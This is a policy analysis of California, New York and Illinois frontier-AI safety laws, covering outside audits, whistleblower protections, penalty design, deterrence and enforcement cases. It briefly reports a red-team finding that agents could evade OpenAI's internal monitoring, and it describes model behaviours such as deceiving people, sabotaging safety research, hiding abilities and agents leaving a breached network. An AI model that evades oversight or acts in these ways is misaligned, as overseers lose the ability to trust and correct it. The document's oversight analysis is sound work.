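Self-assessment is still not a better alternative, because a developer has the same incentives as its auditor and stronger ones of its own. Even a friendly auditor has to sign a report, explain its methods and risk some of its reputation on the result.

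### What outside reviewers could confirm in 2026

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

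METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters more as models improve, because their limited capability is the reassurance most likely to disappear.

The review also shows the value of unredacted access. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

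A compliance audit could have missed most of this. An auditor might have found that Anthropic carried out every assessment it had promised and published accurate summaries as required. METR asked whether those assessments justified the conclusion, a harder question that the Illinois audit does not clearly require anyone to answer.

Two days later, METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on the test with deep access to the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

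Both companies cooperated voluntarily. A developer that expected a bad review could refuse, because no state law would force it to cooperate. Readers can therefore learn little from the published reviews about how well developers that refuse outside review manage the same risks.

### Which employees the whistleblower rules protect

An employee may know about a false report months before an auditor arrives. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers, including the smaller ones, from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures. The New York Act has no such section.

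The whistleblower protections cover only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity tester would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard executives discussing a hidden test result would not. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties probably would not qualify either.

California's July 2025 draft protected employees in general and barred developers from silencing outside firms that provided services related to catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff. Legislators later removed contractors from the protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

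The loss of protection for contractors also weakens the other checks. An outside tester may be the first to notice that a developer has misreported the tester's results. But the tester is not a covered employee under the California Act's whistleblower section, and may have signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

Critics are right that coverage is narrow, but "illusion" goes too far. California's general whistleblower law already protects other employees who report suspected violations of law to certain recipients. The salesperson could use it to report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because the Act prohibits such statements. The gap is widest when a release is dangerous but legal. The Act would protect a covered employee who reported that danger, but the salesperson would have no violation to report. Bommasani and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested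 that legislators consider protecting reports of risks even when no law is broken.

### What employees can report, and to whom

An employee who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not be enough, nor would a complaint about biased hiring software.

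In California, an employee can make the disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes journalists, so an employee who goes to a newspaper first cannot rely on these sections. California's list also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there.

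Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must update the employee on the investigation every month, so they need a way to reply without learning who the employee is. Officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least every three months, though a report need not go to any officer or director it accuses.

An anonymous complaint may still reveal who made it. If only four people saw a failed test, an executive who reads a complaint about it will know that it probably came from one of them. An employee in that position may prefer to report to the attorney general. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals about such reports every year from January 2027, which should give the first public sign of whether anyone uses the law.

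### Proving retaliation

California makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must first show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this rule as it appeared in the July 2025 draft, and the enacted law keeps it.

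Suppose a safety engineer reports a falsified test to the attorney general on 3 May and is laid off with 40 colleagues on 1 June. The timing might be enough to suggest that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company may well win if it can produce a layoff list from April with the engineer's name on it, but it will struggle to meet the higher standard if a manager added the name on 20 May. The court can also order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

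The Illinois Act copies California's description of which whistleblowers qualify for protection but leaves out much of what makes that protection useful. It has no rule on the burden of proof in its whistleblower section and creates no private right to sue, and its main penalty clause does not list retaliation as a violation. An employee would have to rely mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law leaves in place.

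### The Carnegie group's advice for California

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the California Act into practice, on 10 November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies should verify the companies' claims.

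They argue that California's early decisions will shape how it manages risk for years. Those decisions include how detailed frameworks should be, how to sort incident reports, and which companies the policies should cover. For the longer term, they want better model evaluations and fuller incident reporting, and they want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might then advance very quickly.

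This is sensible advice, but state officials cannot follow all of it under the present law. The Office of Emergency Services can decide how to sort the reports it receives, but only the legislature can change which companies the Act covers or widen the definition of an incident. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the Act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The Act is also weak on the verification half of "trust but verify", because it provides no auditor and does not require developers to give outside evaluators access.

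### What AB 1 would add

In September 2026, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and its companion, SB 27, implement the administration's recommendations and in some places go further.

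The table compares the current law with the bill as described by Mowshowitz and in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

| | California Act now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
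| Catastrophic risk assessment | As the developer's own framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Independent check | None | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
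| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services could issue them |

At $2 per chip-hour, the earlier estimate of about $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations implies about $14 million for 10^25. Many more companies could cross the new, lower compute threshold, but the new research spending threshold would spare those with modest budgets the heaviest duties. A lab that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year and sells nothing would have to meet all the duties, which closes one of the largest gaps in the current revenue test.

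Mowshowitz adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to consider that risk before using a new model in its own research. A report published at the model's release would come too late for this.

The embedded evaluators are the biggest change. In Illinois, a developer could skip an assessment and start using a dangerous model internally in February 2028, and the public might learn about the skipped assessment from an audit in 2029. An evaluator inside the company could notice that the assessment was missing before the developer started using the model. Having the state assign evaluators would also stop developers from choosing lenient ones, one of the problems the Gujarat experiment tackled.

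American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and limits how long they stay at one site, since inspectors who work beside the same people for years may become too sympathetic to them. AI evaluators would face the same pressure, and many might hope to work for a developer later. California would also have to compete with other employers for a small pool of candidates and protect the trade secrets its evaluators saw.

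Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also says it would strengthen whistleblower protections. Those protections would need to cover people who work inside a developer but are not its employees in order to support the new evaluators. California's legislature left this group out in 2025.

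## How penalties are set and whether they deter

An auditor or a whistleblower may show that a developer broke the law, but that will change little unless the developer faces consequences. All three states rely mainly on civil penalties, which are fines a court can impose without a criminal conviction. The state attorney general brings the case.

### Amounts and triggers

The California Act allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation (AGORA archive). The amended New York Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate text). The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same amounts as New York.

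The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The statutes set no minimum and do not explain what makes a violation severe, so a judge could fine one developer $5,000 and another $1 million under the same clause. A large frontier developer can face a fine in any of the three states if it:

1. fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that does not comply;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement that the law bans;
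3. fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires;
4. fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Illinois adds a fifth trigger, failing to have the yearly independent audit carried out.

None of these triggers requires the state to prove intent or that anyone was hurt, although the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith still applies to the second. An employee who accidentally leaves a required summary out of a transparency report could therefore expose the company to a fine.

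A few duties are missing from the list of penalty triggers. For example, a developer must keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, but destroying them early matches none of the triggers unless the developer promised in its own framework to keep them.

New York and Illinois have a separate, fixed penalty of $1,000 a day for large frontier developers that operate in the state without filing an ownership statement, or that don't correct false information in one. The state agency can impose this penalty itself after a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid share of the agency's running costs from a developer.

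A developer that failed to file its ownership statement for a whole year would owe $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The state could arguably also seek a fine of up to $1 million, because the statement is a document that the developer must send and both laws add the daily penalty to any other penalty.

### Smaller developers have duties without a stated fine

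The main penalty clause in each of the three laws applies only to a "large frontier developer". Smaller frontier developers have a lighter set of duties, but none of the laws sets a fine for breaking them.

Suppose a lab had revenue of $450 million in 2026. In March 2027 it loses control of a frontier model, the model injures a worker, and the lab deliberately hides the incident from all three states. The lab has broken all three laws, but no attorney general can recover the fines described above. If its revenue had been $510 million, it could have faced fines of up to $1 million in each state.

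The drafting history may explain why the penalties apply only to large developers. California's bill of July 2025 placed duties only on large developers, so a penalty clause that named them covered everyone with a duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause that month without explaining the limit. Legislators later added lighter duties for smaller companies but did not extend the penalty clause to them. They may have meant to spare these companies, or they may have overlooked the gap. New York and Illinois then adopted the same limit.

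Smaller developers could still face penalties under other laws, which all three statutes leave in place. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices. A court might treat a breach of the California Act as an unlawful business practice, but a developer that hid a single incident could then be fined just $2,500.

### What counts as one violation

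The maximum fine applies to each violation, but none of the statutes defines a violation. Suppose a large developer releases two models on 1 March 2028 and describes both in one system card, which it publishes 30 days late. The developer had also committed in its framework to run three safety tests on every model, but it ran none of them on either model. The possible fine depends heavily on whether the court counts violations by system card, model, day late or skipped test.

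| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each late document | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model released without its report | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each broken promise to test a model | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each day the document was late | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |

The late system card and the skipped tests fall under different triggers, so a court could also add them together. The late card and six broken promises to test would make seven violations, with a maximum total penalty of $7 million in California and $19 million in either of the other states.

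The statutes refer to "a compliant document", "a statement" and, in California and New York, "an incident", which suggests that each document, false statement and unreported incident is a separate violation. But the provision on broken promises refers to the framework as a whole, so if a developer failed to comply with its framework six times, it and the state could disagree over whether that was one violation or six.

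Counting each day as a separate violation is harder to defend, at least in New York and Illinois, because legislators there set an explicit daily penalty for missing ownership statements but not for missing safety documents.

New York and Illinois also leave open when a violation counts as a later one. If every violation after the first counts, even within one lawsuit, the six skipped tests could cost $16 million. If a violation counts only when it is committed after a court has found an earlier one, the maximum for those tests in a first case would be $6 million.

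California courts applying other laws have sometimes counted many separate violations in a single case. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but each of more than 240,000 misleading communications counted as a violation.

A judge would be very unlikely to multiply $1 million by a number like that, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines could limit the total. But a developer that made the same false safety claim in a system card, a blog post and testimony to legislators could plausibly face three fines.

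### How the figures fell

SB 1047 would have based its largest fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Using the earlier estimate of $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the maximum fines would have been about $14 million and $42 million.

The bill covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving one would always have exceeded $10 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill also covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Even if a court had counted only the cost of fine-tuning, the maximum would have been just over $1 million, slightly more than California can now seek for one violation by any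 developer.

SB 1047 would have reserved these fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The California Act lets the state fine a developer before any such harm or risk arises, but the fines are much smaller. The Assembly committee called the new system "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

When SB 53 reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, its penalty amounts were blank. The committee's amendments that month set a tiered scale. In the table, "danger" means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophic risk.

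| Violation | Maximum in the July 2025 draft | Maximum in the California Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee's September analysis describes the change as a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum did fall by that much for the worst repeat offenders, but it rose a hundredfold for honest paperwork mistakes.

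Under the July draft, a developer that unknowingly committed a harmless violation for the first time would have had 30 days to correct it after a notice from the attorney general. For example, a developer that forgot to publish a report in March and received a notice in June could have published the report within 30 days and paid nothing. The enacted law does not give developers this right.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that $1 million was excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their concern about honest mistakes is fair, but the fine must reflect the violation's severity, so a court should impose far less than the maximum for a harmless error. The July scale would have made that result more predictable. But it would also have required the state to prove what the developer knew before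 seeking the larger fines, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes an early version of New York's bill that also set fines as percentages, up to 5% of total compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 replaced these limits with $10 million and $30 million. The fixed limits were higher than the percentage limits for models that cost less than $200 million to train, and lower for more expensive models.

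The March 2026 amendment then cut both figures by 90%. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Mondaq, so the $3 million maximum for later violations was probably a concession to legislators.

The next table applies each set of figures to a model that cost $500 million to train.

| Law or bill | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million | $150 million |
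| New York, early version | $25 million | $75 million |
| New York, December 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| California, July 2025 draft | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to $10 million |
| California Act | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York Act as amended, and Illinois Act | $1 million | $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the current New York amounts, but many other pages still show the old ones. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), for example, presents the old fines of $10 million and $30 million as New York law. Readers can quickly spot the superseded text by its section number, because the amended law puts penalties in section 1427 and uses section 1422 for incident reports.

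### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter the company, the fine must therefore satisfy:

F > G / p

F is the fine, G is what the company gains from the violation, and p is the chance that the state catches the company and makes it pay.

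If a company has a 10% chance of being fined for a violation, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $100,000 to it. Deterring a violation worth $100 million would require a fine of more than $1 billion.

A developer could plausibly gain $100 million by violating its own framework. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $25 million a week, and its developer releases it four weeks early by skipping the outside testing its framework promised. A single $1 million fine would not deter this even if the state caught every such violation. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the state would have to count the early release as about 1,000 separate violations in California, or about 334 in New York, for the expected fines to equal the gain.

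The chance of being caught varies widely between duties. Anyone can check a website for a missing framework, so the chance may be close to 100%, and a $1 million fine could deter a developer from skipping the framework to save a few hundred thousand dollars. An unreported incident may be known only to a few employees. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the same fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than $20,000. The penalties therefore best deter the most visible violations, though concealed incidents and skipped tests may be far more dangerous.

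A developer could save money by skipping one Illinois audit, because the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million and the earlier estimate put the audit's cost at about $1.5 million. The developer would probably be caught, since it must publish the auditor's report. A second skipped audit could bring a fine of $3 million, so skipping again would not be worth it.

Legislators could instead base fines on expected harm. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand, the expected harm from skipping it is $10 million. If the developer has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $100 million for the expected penalty to equal that harm. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million.

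Raising the fine for broken promises to these levels would strengthen developers' incentive to write vague frameworks. The problem is smaller for missing documents and hidden incidents, because the statutes define those duties and a developer cannot weaken them with vague wording. A legislature could therefore raise the fines for those violations first, and raise the fine for broken promises only if it also set minimum standards for frameworks.

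### European fines based on turnover

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of revenue.

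Even the European maximum would not always deter a company that cared only about money. If the chance of paying were 10%, a €600 million fine would deter violations that gained the company up to €60 million. Deterring a violation that gained it €100 million would require about a 17% chance of paying.

Other differences between the European and American rules also affect deterrence. To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, which the state laws don't require. But the Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model, and the main penalty clause does not exempt providers with low revenue.

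Experience with the EU's data protection law suggests that regulators will impose large fines based on turnover, though they may stay well below the maximum. That law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1% of the company's revenue the previous year.

Turnover, like the American revenue threshold, works poorly as a measure for a lab that has investors but no sales. Three per cent of its turnover would be zero, so only the €15 million alternative would apply. SB 1047's percentage of training cost would have suited such a lab better, because the fine would have grown with its spending on the model.

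### Costs beyond the fine

The deterrence calculation leaves out a company's possible losses besides the fine, such as the cost of injury lawsuits, which the statutes still allow. The same conduct can also violate several states' laws. Once all three state laws are fully in force, a developer that releases a model in those states without the required report could face combined penalties of up to $3 million for the first such release and $7 million for the next.

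Directors also have reasons not to break the rules and simply pay the fine. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated, directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law breach their duty to it, even if the violation is profitable. Shareholders could sue them for this. The threat of a lawsuit does much less to discourage carelessness, because directors breach this duty only if they knew about the violation.

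Some companies may also want to comply but fear being undercut by competitors that don't. In a letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers might face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A modest fine can help such a company if it makes everyone expect compliance, because safety staff can then argue that the law requires a test.

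A small fine can weaken people's sense of obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a study of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. At those centres, late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. A company with lawyers and directors may respond differently, but the study is a reason not to assume that any fine is better than none.

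Reputation could matter more than all of these, and the best evidence about it comes from other kinds of misconduct. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined 585 American companies that federal regulators had accused of misrepresenting their finances. They estimated that damage to the companies' reputations cost them more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined. If a false statement about AI safety had a similar effect, a $1 million fine could come with a further loss of $7.5 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the combined loss of $8.5 million would deter violations that gained a company up to $850,000.

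For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when news of their violations came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. It found little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. This is probably because customers and investors stop trusting a company that has deceived them, but may keep dealing with one that has harmed strangers.

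Frontier AI violations could mainly affect a developer's customers or mainly endanger other people. A developer that lied to business customers about its safeguards would probably lose some of them. Customers would have less reason to leave a developer that skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons, because this would mostly endanger people who had never bought anything from it.

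## Enforcement: who can act and what has happened so far

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Anyone else who believes a developer has broken one of these laws can complain to the state but cannot sue under the statute, except that covered safety employees in California can sue over retaliation. They can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get their job back while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

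The New York Act states that it creates no private right of action. California's Act, as archived by AGORA, allows only the attorney general to seek its civil penalty but does not rule out private suits under other laws.

### The agencies behind the attorneys general

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The statute calls it only "the office". Governor Hochul had already announced plans for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT now serves as that office.

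| | California Office of Emergency Services | New York's DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | General |
| Can add reporting duties | No | Yes, if they help safety and transparency |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes |
| Charges on developers | None | Large developers share its costs |
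| Penalties it can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day over ownership statements, plus unpaid charges |

Illinois also charges large developers a fee and lets its emergency management agency impose the same daily penalty.

DIGIT's power to make rules could matter most. The New York State Legislature specifically allowed it to consider requiring more information after an incident. For instance, DIGIT could give a developer 30 days to explain what caused an incident and how it fixed the problem, neither of which the short initial report has to cover. A developer that ignored such a rule could probably face the attorney general's ordinary penalty for failing to send a document required under the Act. California would need a new statute to get the same information.

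New York officials can also use the state's register as a starting point for enforcement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more.

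This resembles a licence, but the Act gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The Act requires DIGIT to leave contact details out of its public list of developers, which suggests that DIGIT may publish the ownership information.

DIGIT also runs the registration portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services said DIGIT opened the portal on 10 November 2026, and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

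A different team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, will bring lawsuits. Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November, and it will lead enforcement of the New York Act. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users and on harmful intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

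Both New York teams are new. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September, and the attorney general was still hiring for ASSET in November. But the Department of Financial Services has relevant experience. Since 2017 it has enforced a cybersecurity rule that gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report serious incidents, the same period the New York Act allows.

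### A skipped test, from release to judgment

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework, "Before deploying a frontier model, we will study whether it helps untrained volunteers carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure." On 2 March 2027 the company releases a model in California without doing the study. In its transparency report, the company claims that it completed every assessment in its framework and that the model stayed below every threshold.

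**How the state finds out.** The transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments, so a careful reader might notice that it never mentions volunteers, but a short summary could leave them out even if the company had recruited some. ARI argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In this case, an engineer who knows that nobody recruited any volunteers tips off the attorney general in May.

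New York is adding other ways to check on developers. In September the attorney general's office publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state also plans a centre to test frontier systems independently (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). If the centre found that a model gave novices a lot of help, and the developer had concluded the opposite, the attorney general would have reason to ask how the developer reached that conclusion.

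No clause in the California Act lets officials demand a company's test records, so the attorney general would rely on a general power to issue investigative subpoenas, which can compel documents and testimony before any lawsuit. A useful subpoena would cover the study plan, any payments to volunteers, the messages in which executives approved the release, and each version of the framework. The company could object that the request was too broad, or withhold its lawyers' advice, and a judge would settle the dispute.

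**What the state must prove.** The usual civil standard would apply, so the attorney general would have to show that each of these points is more likely true than not:

1. The company was a large frontier developer, which requires evidence of both its training compute and its revenue.
2. The framework in force on 2 March promised the study and covered this model.
3. The company released the model without doing the study.

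The state could add a second claim over the transparency report, but it would have to show that the statement about completing every assessment was materially false or misleading.

**Where the wording helps the company.** The sentence in the framework could decide the first claim.

| What the framework promised | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We will do a volunteer study before every deployment." | The company broke its promise |
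| "We will do a volunteer study for models in our high-risk tier." | The dispute moves to whether the model belonged in that tier, which the company itself decides |
| "We will do a volunteer study where appropriate." | The company probably wins, unless its own staff had concluded that the study was appropriate |
| "We may do a volunteer study." | The company wins |

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the second claim. It would probably help the company if the employee who wrote the transparency report had relied on a normally reliable tracking system that wrongly marked the study as finished. It probably wouldn't help if the engineer had emailed the employee a correction the day before. Either way, the company skipped the study, though a judge might consider an honest mistake less severe.

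If the state won both claims, the court could impose a penalty of up to $2 million, counting one violation for each claim. An investigation and trial could easily last until 2029, and the company might have replaced the model several times by then. The Act's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty and does not authorise a judge to order the missing study or take the model off the market.

### California's unfair competition law

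The state would have to rely on another law to get a court order of that kind. A breach of the California Act might count as an unlawful practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to order a company to stop such practices. If so, the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the company from selling the model until it had done the study. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under this law, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the attorney general.

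Private plaintiffs may also be able to enforce the California Act through the state's Unfair Competition Law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private plaintiff to use that law to sue shops for selling cigarettes to children, even though the tobacco statute gave private persons no right to sue. A developer would argue that the California Act is different because it reserves enforcement for the attorney general. A plaintiff could reply that the Act reserves only its own penalty and expressly preserves remedies under existing law. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point.

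Voters restricted private lawsuits in 2004. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice, and can win an injunction or get money back but cannot collect damages or penalties. Fear of an engineered pandemic would not be enough to sue, but a hospital that paid $40,000 for access to a model because it believed a false safety claim might qualify.

Private plaintiffs already bring unfair competition claims against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, combines such a claim with claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

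New York's attorney general can similarly use Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law to seek an injunction and restitution when a business engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Skipping the same test across several releases could qualify, though skipping it once might not.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the California Act came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, and depended on ambiguous wording. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

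The policy was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring such a model to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

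OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

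OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. In court, that evidence could help OpenAI show that it had considered the question, but it would be weaker evidence that OpenAI had reached the right answer. The state would not have to accept OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework, although a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for choosing a plausible interpretation.

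OpenAI has another possible defence. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI could argue that it applied the High category as a precaution and that the framework's stricter requirements never took effect. Accepting that argument would let a company take credit for classifying a model cautiously and then deny that the classification committed it to anything.

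If a system card later narrows a promise in the framework, the state could call that a material change, which requires a published justification, while the company would say it was explaining what the promise always meant. OpenAI now has a separate framework for complying with the Act, so a similar complaint today would have to rely on that document.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has announced no penalty over the release. Officials may have rejected the complaint, may still be examining it or may never have taken it up.

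### Investigations and lawsuits

The Hugging Face breach in July led the California Department of Justice to open a formal investigation, and at the end of September Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said at the time that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

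In mid-November, about four months after the breach became public, Bonta sued OpenAI. The central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

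A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. The state can use this doctrine without showing that the breach was a critical safety incident. An emergency services official had told legislators in August that it was not one. The remedy can also go well beyond a fine. In a California case over lead paint, manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, largely to clean up homes. It is much less clear what a company would have to clean up after its AI agents have left someone else's network.

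Florida, which has no equivalent of the California Act, had sued first. On 1 June its attorney general filed ten claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit mainly concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

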